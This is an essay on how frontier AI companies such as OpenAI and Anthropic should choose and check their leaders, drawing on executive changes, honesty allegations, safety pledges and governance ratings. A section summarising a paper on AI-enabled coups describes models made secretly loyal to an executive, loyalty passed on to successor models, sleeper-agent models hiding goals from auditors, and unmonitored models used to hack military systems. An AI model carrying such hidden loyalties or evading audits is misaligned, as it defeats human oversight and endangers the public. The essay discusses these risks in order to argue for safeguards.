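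It is also hard to say how much of the fundraising was Altman's doing. In a leadership announcement, OpenAI (2022) credited Brad Lightcap, later its chief operating officer, with scaling the company's "capital base". In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman was asked how he had closed so many deals in two months. He talked about delegating to good people and added that "more of the world wants to work with us". By then OpenAI had the most popular AI product in the world, and many competent executives could have raised money for the company. The 2019 deal is better evidence of Altman's personal skill, because OpenAI had almost nothing to sell then.

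Scientists can raise money too. Sutskever did so without a product, and Amodei's Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing in history in November 2026. So the argument shows that a frontier company needs someone investors will back, but not that its leader needs a business career.

### Fame, persuasion and operating skill

"Business skill" covers abilities that don't always go together. Fame gets a leader a meeting with a president or a sovereign wealth fund, and persuasive skill gets the other side to agree to something. Afterwards, the company needs operating skill to hire staff, divide computing power and make a product that customers will pay for.

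Altman has the first two. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. In September 2026 he attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI. He has also become the person who explains OpenAI's accidents to the public. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called for common standards among AI companies and for cooperation between the United States and China on safety rules. He said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. But he told the podcast host Tyler Cowen that pretending to be a politician was "not my natural strength".

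Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another of its co-founders, has increasingly taken over operations. He is an engineer and was the first chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. By August 2026 he was in effect running OpenAI day to day and controlled ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, business sales and data centre construction, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Altman remained the public face and focused on long-term direction and the planned stock market listing.

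OpenAI seems to have arrived at this arrangement partly by accident. In the 2025 interview, Altman said he used to spend a lot of time on product strategy but had handed it to someone who was "much better at it than me". This was presumably Fidji Simo, the former head of Instacart, who had recently become his deputy. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Simo went on medical leave in April 2026 and Brockman took over her products. She left her post in July and stayed on as an adviser. Lightcap, who had moved from chief operating officer to special projects in April, left in August after eight years. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who had been filling in for both of them, left the same week after eight months in the job. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) describes the sequence. The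 heads of marketing, the video model Sora and the company's science arm had already left, as had several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

The company explained that its business was changing. OpenAI (2026) announced that Dresser was leaving "to pursue other opportunities" and that her successor, Dali Rajic, would build a sales organisation for the next phase. Brockman, not Altman, spoke for management in the announcement. He told CNBC that OpenAI's departures were not unusual and that people just scrutinised them more. "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant," he said, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

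An unnamed source gave a different account in Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), calling the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that Brockman had phoned Dresser to tell her that her time at the company was ending, which is hard to reconcile with the official version. Simo's illness fits neither story. TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) described investors as worried. People who study stock market listings told The Verge that leadership changes are normal before a listing, but that so many in so short a time are not.

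Early results under Brockman are mixed. Annualised revenue from business customers rose 32% in July alone. But by the end of November, OpenAI's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast for the quarter. Lichtenberg noted that the Wall Street Journal attributed this to a lukewarm reception of the GPT-6.2 models.

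OpenAI's experience suggests that one person doesn't need all three abilities. Anthropic also divides the work. Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, has long run much of the business. But a chief executive who can't run operations needs to be good at choosing someone who can, and needs a replacement when that person falls ill. OpenAI lost three senior business leaders in about a month, and one man took on much of their work.

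Dividing the work can also make it harder to tell who is responsible for safety. At the end of July, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and spread the work among other teams. In August, Brockman wrote that the Hugging Face break-in showed that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not said who now signs off on assessments of catastrophic risk. Altman can promise the public a credible safety case for every model, but outsiders can't tell whether he or Brockman would have to answer for a bad one.

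Brockman is not much of a check on Altman either. He resigned within hours of the board dismissing Altman in 2023, and that loyalty is a large part of why Altman trusts him with so much.

### What a star costs

A leader is hard to replace when the company depends on that leader's relationships. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, which showed how well he had won them over and how few options that left the directors. Research on celebrated chief executives in other industries gives more reason for caution. Umoh (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge—without a communications chief*, that the company's top communications job had been empty for nine months. Leaving it empty has not made OpenAI any less dependent on Altman's public image. One option was for the new communications chief to report to Brockman.

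A leader who is a well-connected investor can also have conflicts of interest. By 2024 Altman had stakes in hundreds of companies, worth at least $2.8 billion by the Wall Street Journal's estimate, and some of them did business with OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up Altman had personally invested in. In May 2024 it agreed to pay for data from Reddit, where he was one of the largest shareholders. In January 2026 it invested in Merge Labs, a brain-implant company he had co-founded. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. His supporters reasonably take this as a sign that money isn't his motive, but it also means he could gain more from a deal that favours one of his other companies than from one that favours OpenAI.

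OpenAI has responded that other people make these decisions. It said that its chief operating officer led the Reddit deal and its independent directors approved it. Bret Taylor, the board chair, has said that Altman is open about his investments and follows the company's rules on conflicts. Altman also stepped down as chair of Oklo, a nuclear power company, in 2025, which made it easier for Oklo to negotiate with OpenAI. These are the normal remedies, and they help, but the chief operating officer reported to Altman and would have known what his boss owned.

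The most common complaint about Altman is that he tells each audience what it wants to hear. In May 2023, when senators were worried about AI, he proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told a Senate committee more worried about China that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He called advertising a last resort in 2024, but told Cowen in 2025 that some kinds of ads might be good, and by late 2026 OpenAI was selling ads. In 2016 he called Trump an unprecedented threat to America, but in the week of the Stargate announcement he wrote that watching the president more carefully had changed his mind.

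Altman's defenders can answer that a leader ought to change his mind in a field that moves this fast, and that he made each of these reversals in public, where anyone could compare his statements. Persuading people also requires some attention to what they care about. This is a fair defence against the charge of lying, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know what OpenAI will do next year, and the changes tended to suit OpenAI's interests at the time. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman gathered more serious complaints about his honesty. He has since said that he isn't proud of being conflict-averse, a much milder description of what may be the same habit.

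Brockman makes it harder still to tell where OpenAI stands. While Altman was asking for common safety standards, Brockman, OpenAI's president, had put millions of dollars of his own money into Leading the Future, a $100 million political action committee that lobbies against AI regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Brockman has also dined at the White House and appeared with Trump in Tokyo. Supporters of a well-connected leader want this sort of access, but it may have made the company's reputation more partisan. Axios (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

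### Does the public trust any of them?

Altman has standing with investors and heads of government, but not with most voters, and he is less famous than people in the industry might assume. In April 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults for their opinions of various technology executives. *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% weren't familiar with him, 24% had no view either way, 28% had an unfavourable opinion and 18% had a favourable one, with a margin of error of 2.3 points.

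In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, Microsoft's Satya Nadella ranked first, trusted by 35%, and Altman second, trusted by 31%. But Gizmodo's rounded figures put distrust of both Altman and Amodei at about 75%, which would place Altman behind Zuckerberg and Musk, so his rank is uncertain. The sample was apparently 1,088 people, the figure in Internet Info Agency's *Survey* (2026), whose other results match.

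If these numbers are roughly right, young Americans trust a safety researcher no more than a dealmaker. They may be judging the industry more than the individuals. In August, 8% of Americans told Pew that they were more excited than concerned about AI, down from 18% in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. A board that wants a chief executive whom the public already trusts on AI would struggle to find one among the people now doing the job.

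### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which Dario Amodei refused to compromise, is the best test of whether a leader's diplomacy matters. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would accept no restrictions. Amodei said publicly that he could not in good conscience give way. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic's finance chief warned a court that this could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

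Anthropic argues that the government punished it for speaking out. In August a federal court in California agreed about one designation, ruling it unconstitutional retaliation. The government argues that the armed forces can't rely on a supplier that can alter its product and wants to decide which lawful operations the product may support. On September 25 a federal appeals court accepted part of this argument and upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

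The stance lost Anthropic government business but doesn't seem to have seriously weakened the company, whose revenue reportedly passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, before its record listing. Some of the publicity helped, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. A supporter of Amodei could say that customers and researchers value a leader who means what he says. A critic could say that Anthropic succeeded because its models were good, and that a more tactful leader would also have kept the Pentagon as a customer.

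OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman had said that he shared Anthropic's limits, and maintained that the new contract respected them, though he later admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". If the two companies really wanted the same protections, Altman negotiated what Amodei had failed to get through confrontation, which is a strong argument for a diplomatic leader. But OpenAI's contract allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, and relied heavily on existing law to rule out the uses that Anthropic had wanted the contract itself to forbid. Critics therefore argued that Altman had won the business by accepting terms that Amodei had turned down.

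## The case for a leader chosen for commitment to the mission

Anthropic lost a large customer when Amodei refused to accept the Pentagon's terms. Whether or not the refusal was good diplomacy, people who want a leader committed to the mission look for this kind of decision. They also value technical knowledge and business skill, but they worry more about what a leader will use them for.

Most frontier AI companies say they have a noble purpose. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. No candidate for chief executive would say they oppose either purpose, so a board that wants a committed leader needs evidence of commitment that it can check.

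### Cost, money and candour

The best evidence of a leader's commitment to the mission is that they have given up profit, market position or personal power for it when someone who cared only about money would have acted differently. A lot of safety work doesn't meet this test because it is also good for business. For example, stopping a model from leaking customers' data makes it a better product, so a leader who cared only about money would do it too.

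It also helps if the leader has limited money at stake. A sincere person with a fortune in the company's shares may still be too quick to believe that a model is safe. Directors can check a shareholding more easily than other signs of commitment, but doing so does little to help them identify people who want power or fame more than money.

A committed leader also tells directors bad news, even when it may lead them to overrule the leader. Directors can test this candor by comparing what the leader told them with what they learn from staff, documents and outside evaluators. If a leader isn't candid, directors can't trust the evidence of what the leader has sacrificed for the mission either, since they usually hear about it from the leader.

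### Why aims matter when the rules run out

No contract can cover every decision. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and since the 1980s Oliver Hart and others have argued that what matters is who decides whatever the contract leaves open. At a frontier AI company, that person is usually the chief executive. A board can forbid the release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk, but somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable and how hard to look for problems. The board can offer a bonus for safety, but nobody has a good measure of safety, so the bonus would probably reward high test scores instead.

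The directors may also never find out about many of these decisions, such as cutting a week of testing to three days or putting a weaker team on it. A leader who cares about the mission has a reason to do the testing properly anyway.

Anthropic has made this argument about its own founders. It called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft of its stock market filing, according to a Reuters story carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Anthropic used this to justify giving them 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a company called the Founder LLC. It also warned investors that its decisions might hurt its financial interests, even in the long term.

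The company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity. It also chose not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. As far as outsiders know, no contract required either choice. The decision on video is weaker evidence of commitment to the mission, though, because a leader who cared only about profit might also have skipped an expensive product to concentrate on business customers.

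A leader's commitment may also spread to other companies through recruitment. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's staff joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in it. Amodei is describing his own success, but his account is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

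### What a six-week delay cost, and what it bought

Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 looks like a sacrifice that shows commitment, especially since no accident forced it, whereas an accident had forced OpenAI's pause. Anthropic had also promised less. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did too. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI.

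But it is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors don't seem to have expected much harm, perhaps because they thought Anthropic was far enough ahead to delay the release. Unconfirmed rumours also circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which makes the rise harder to interpret.

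The staff transfers may be more expensive. Anthropic first moved dozens of people to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It then began moving about 100 more, including several senior leaders.

Some people doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a public deception. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who should be able to tell whether the delay was real.

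However much the delay hurt Anthropic, it probably gave the world very little extra time. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, added that the group's model probably underestimated the effect slightly.

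The model uses "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train AI with improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute AI would need to reach milestones such as doing all of a company's coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes their favourite method, which starts from how much AI already speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how long that gain takes to double, to 1, then 2, then 4, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they would expect from an AI that could replace the engineers.

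In the model, better AI also speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. The effect of a delay is how much later AI reaches a milestone than it would have without the delay. The group reports medians because its estimates vary widely with the assumptions.

Postponing a training run by six weeks sets Anthropic back only a few days, largely because its research continues. Staff can keep improving their algorithms with the models they already have, and the postponed run will benefit from whatever they find. The company mainly loses the extra help that a new model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

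Lifland expects more from Amodei's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors. If it applied to every new model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even this delay is modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

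These rough numbers come from forecasters who would prefer an immediate pause and who published them a day after Amodei's essay. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had also just forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, sooner than many others expect. The estimate also doesn't cover every purpose of the delay, such as protecting a model from thieves, which could matter a great deal even if AI as a whole advances on schedule.

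So the estimate is good evidence that one company's restraint does little to slow AI down, but weaker evidence about Amodei's motives. We can judge those better by what Anthropic does with the time. Adler, the former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that companies needed to use any slowdown to put in place "serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing. If Anthropic starts training in January with little to show for the delay, the delay will look more like publicity.

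### What Anthropic's founders would keep

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They hold about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 per share, the price at which Anthropic sold shares in November, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

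The pledge would reduce a founder's financial interest in the company by four-fifths. A 10% rise in the share price now makes each founder about $2 billion richer on paper, and after the donations it would add about $400 million. That is still a lot of money, but a person who already has $4 billion has little use for more.

The founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the prospectus quoted in Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. Selling restrictions may also lock up their shares for up to a year after the listing. Until they give the shares away, they have as much at stake as any other billionaire founder.

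People who plan to give their shares to charity also have a reason to want a high share price. A founder who hopes to spend $16 billion on curing diseases would have $32 billion if the shares doubled. Anthropic's charitable fund creates a similar incentive, because the board may add another 2% of the company to it each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set level. Wanting more money for charity is a much better motive than greed, but it could still lead someone to release a model too early.

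The founders can give away up to 98% of their shares and keep their say in the Founder LLC, as Sataua (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A supporter may want exactly that, since the founders would keep control of the company with much less money at stake. But the pledges don't address the suspicion that the founders want power more than money.

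Philanthropy isn't proof of honesty either. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised to give away nearly all of his fortune. Many people took the promise as a sign of good character, but a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

The founders could make their pledges much more convincing by making them binding. They could sign an irrevocable agreement now to transfer the shares as soon as the restrictions end, or give them to a foundation they don't control.

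Altman does well on this measure, at least at OpenAI, where by his own account he had no shares. His critics mostly have a different complaint.

### The New Yorker investigation of Altman

In April 2026 The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an investigation of more than 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Altman gave them many interviews, as Daring Fireball noted in *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026).

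The main allegation is that Altman repeatedly misled the people he worked with, including the directors who were supposed to oversee him. Much of it comes from Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In the autumn of 2023 he compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, and sent them to other directors as disappearing messages. He alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and the board, and had deceived them about internal safety procedures. The first item on his list of Altman's habits was "Lying", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the article. Sutskever told one director that he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button". Two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, felt that the material confirmed concerns they already had. The board dismissed Altman that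 November and reinstated him within days.

In another story, from when the Amodeis were still at OpenAI, Altman reportedly made an accusation against them and said it came from another executive. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying any such thing. According to someone briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied having made the claim, and she told him he had just said it.

Altman told the reporters that this wasn't quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". His dislike of conflict could explain why he might tell different people different things without planning to deceive anyone. OpenAI said in 2024 that a law firm's review had found his conduct did not require his removal.

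This evidence is not decisive. No single document shows Altman telling the board something he knew to be false about a serious danger. The case rests on a pattern of smaller episodes, many of which depend on people's memories of private conversations, and some of the most damaging accounts come from people who now run competitors. But Sutskever wrote his memos while he still worked at OpenAI, before he had a rival company to promote, and he and the Amodeis complained about similar behaviour years apart. The Italian newspaper Il Post, in *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026), described the article as a portrait of a chronic liar. The evidence doesn't support a description that strong, though it is still quite bad for him.

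A board can reasonably replace a chief executive on less proof than a court would want. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit whose directors had to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Directors with that duty need to know about safety problems, and will learn about most of them from management. If they often have to check whether the chief executive is telling them the truth, they have good reason to look for another one, even if they could never prove a particular lie.

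Anthropic hasn't been perfectly candid either. Mowshowitz complained that its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. Amodei's essays discuss both at length, so people who read only the prospectus would get a more reassuring impression. But lawyers write prospectuses, and this is far less serious than what Sutskever alleged about Altman. Anthropic's letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins is a more worrying example.

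### Anyone can profess a mission

Many people distrust talk of missions because it requires no sacrifice. Amodei called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". By that night, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him about slowing down. Musk, who runs a competitor to OpenAI, has sued it for abandoning its mission. A board that chose its leader based on such statements could hire almost anyone in the industry.

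Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, doubted an earlier call from Anthropic for a way to slow AI down. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". The 14-day training delay is a partial answer to him, since it was a concrete step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed by the delay. He compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

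The reply is that people should judge leaders by what they have given up, and that even small sacrifices are informative. That works for people with a record of sacrifice, but it doesn't help a board much with a candidate who has never had to choose between the mission and a lot of money, and most people haven't.

### Sincere people can still race

A harder problem is that a completely sincere leader can still decide to race. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explained how. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that things will go well if your company builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping on your own would then make disaster more likely, even though a 20% chance of it is already horrifying.

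This reasoning assumes that your company's presence doesn't change the odds. If it has a one in three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%, compared with 60% if you drop out. But if your presence makes everyone hurry, and your rivals would have a 70% chance of a good outcome without you, dropping out gives better odds. Leaders of rival companies can make the same calculation with their own company as the safe one, and they can't all be right.

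Amodei would answer that the race to the top improves everyone's odds, though he admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so getting others to match them isn't worth a faster race. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example without leading.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about the facts. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a chief executive who cared only about the mission could still do great harm by underestimating how hard the problem is.

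Supporters of a committed leader can reply that a leader who doesn't care about the mission would race too, and would have less reason to stop. They can also blame the situation more than the person. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier companies said that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei has asked for laws that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, including a government power to block dangerous training runs. A leader who was only looking for excuses to race probably wouldn't ask for that, although rules that bind everyone would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than slowing down by itself.

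### Conviction and correction

People with strong convictions can also be hard to correct. They have often given up a lot for the cause, so it is painful to be told that they are harming it. They may discount critics who seem to care less than they do. Reuters cited Meta as an example of the danger of visionary chief executives who ignore their shareholders. For years, Meta resisted investors who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

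Amodei's critics include people who share his worries. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

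Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (also quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The promise would mean more if he said what would change his mind. If METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are right, its leaders could fail to notice that the company had passed the point where it should stop. Amodei could publish in advance which test results or incidents would make him halt training, and let someone else judge whether they had occurred.

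Supporters can fairly say that someone who really cares about the mission should want to know when they are wrong, and that a leader who hides bad news or punishes critics lacks the kind of commitment they mean. Inviting evaluators into the company is good evidence that its leaders want to know. But the evaluators can only report what they find, and Anthropic's leaders can still disagree.

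## The case for strong checks on whoever leads

An evaluator who can report problems but can't stop anything is a weak check on a chief executive. Some people want much stronger checks, whoever has the job. Boards sometimes pick the wrong person, and a good person may change after years of power and wealth. Even a leader who never goes wrong has no obvious right to decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear.

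### What Altman and Amodei have said

At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2023 (Robison, 2023), an interviewer asked Altman whether the world should trust him. "You shouldn't," he answered. "No one person should be trusted here." He pointed out that he held no shares with extra votes and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important," according to extracts in Fast Company Middle East.

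The board did fire Altman that November, and he was back within days. The philosopher Toby Ord said, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). Two months later, Altman still maintained that the board "did have all of the power there" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*).

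Amodei has made a similar point about himself. In November 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making the big decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. When the interviewer asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", he replied that no one had. In February 2026 he said that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading these companies (Fortune (2026)). He is right about the randomness, because most of these leaders got the job by founding the company, and nobody chose them for the power they now have.

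Critics doubt that Dario Amodei is sincere about regulation and democratic control of AI. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) suggested he wants the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the whole project of building machines to replace people fails that standard: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance."

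It is also awkward that Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, now hold the kind of voting control that Altman was glad not to have in 2023. They can say it protects the mission from investors, but someone uncomfortable with so much power could give some of it up. So far, Amodei has mostly asked governments to limit everyone's power.

### When a leader no longer needs people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most worrying argument for strong checks. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, and that the leaders of AI companies are among the people most likely to try.

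One argument for strong checks starts from the fact that even dictators need help. Soldiers have to obey them, officials have to run the government, and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. The same is true inside a company. A chief executive who wanted to hide a back door in a model would need engineers to build it and other staff to overlook it or keep quiet.

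AI could take over the work of all these people. Davidson and his co-authors consider systems that outperform top human experts at research, hacking, strategy and weapons design. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could be able to run millions or billions of copies. Competition would push companies and armies to use them in place of staff.

AI systems that replace employees won't necessarily obey the boss unconditionally by default, and the authors expect pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms, but they describe how that could fail. In their example, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but management persuades everyone that these would hurt productivity. The company then has a workforce that will do unethical things for whoever is in charge, even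 if nobody involved was planning a coup.

That person could then tell the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to the systems the company helped build for the army. Outside auditors might find nothing, because they would have weaker AI than the company and perhaps little access to how it trained its models. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though in 2025 these took a lot of skilled work to build and were easy to discover.

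Even if no army used AI, a chief executive might have far better AI than anyone else, because companies have new models for months before releasing them to the public. A leader could demand the newest model without safeguards or monitoring, claiming it would make them more productive, and then use it to break into military systems or secretly design weapons. Seizing power wouldn't require defeating a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

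A plotter would need AI much more capable than it was in 2025. The company would also have to get well ahead of its rivals or deceive them, and the remaining staff would have to miss what was happening while they were still around to see it. A competitor with an equally good model might well expose the scheme. The probability of all this is hard to estimate, and the later conditions are much more speculative than the first. Progress toward the first is already visible. By November 2025 Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's code, according to CBS News, though people still directed that work.

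The argument matters for choosing a leader even if a coup is very unlikely. A chief executive now has to care what staff think, because the company can't run without them. Staff don't always use that power to support oversight (OpenAI's staff used it to bring Altman back), but it is one of the few checks that doesn't depend on anyone's formal authority. If AI does most of the work, a mass resignation becomes much less of a threat, and the board may be the only people left inside the company whose objections count. Judging candidates' character is also of limited help, because the temptation would come years after the appointment.

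Davidson and his co-authors would rather spread power out than have governments take over. They count heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to misuse such systems, and advise against a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other dangers. They say companies should train models to refuse to help with a coup, let independent teams search for secret loyalties, share their best capabilities with several separate organisations, and build security that holds against their own senior executives. A board could adopt that last measure immediately by ruling that nobody, including the chief executive, may use an unreleased model without monitoring.

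The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that nobody could remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and that leaders might never think of seizing power if no clear opportunity came up. The risk that a leader could remove safeguards is a good reason to set them up early, while the chief executive still needs other people's agreement.

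### What twelve companies put in writing

Few companies had done much of this by the end of 2025, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies in which twelve developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and scored each policy from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, one of which is risk governance, meaning who decides and who can challenge the decision.

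The median framework scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. The table gives both scores for seven of the companies, along with two criteria on oversight from above the chief executive.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Board committee that oversees risk | Oversight body outside the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
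| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0% |

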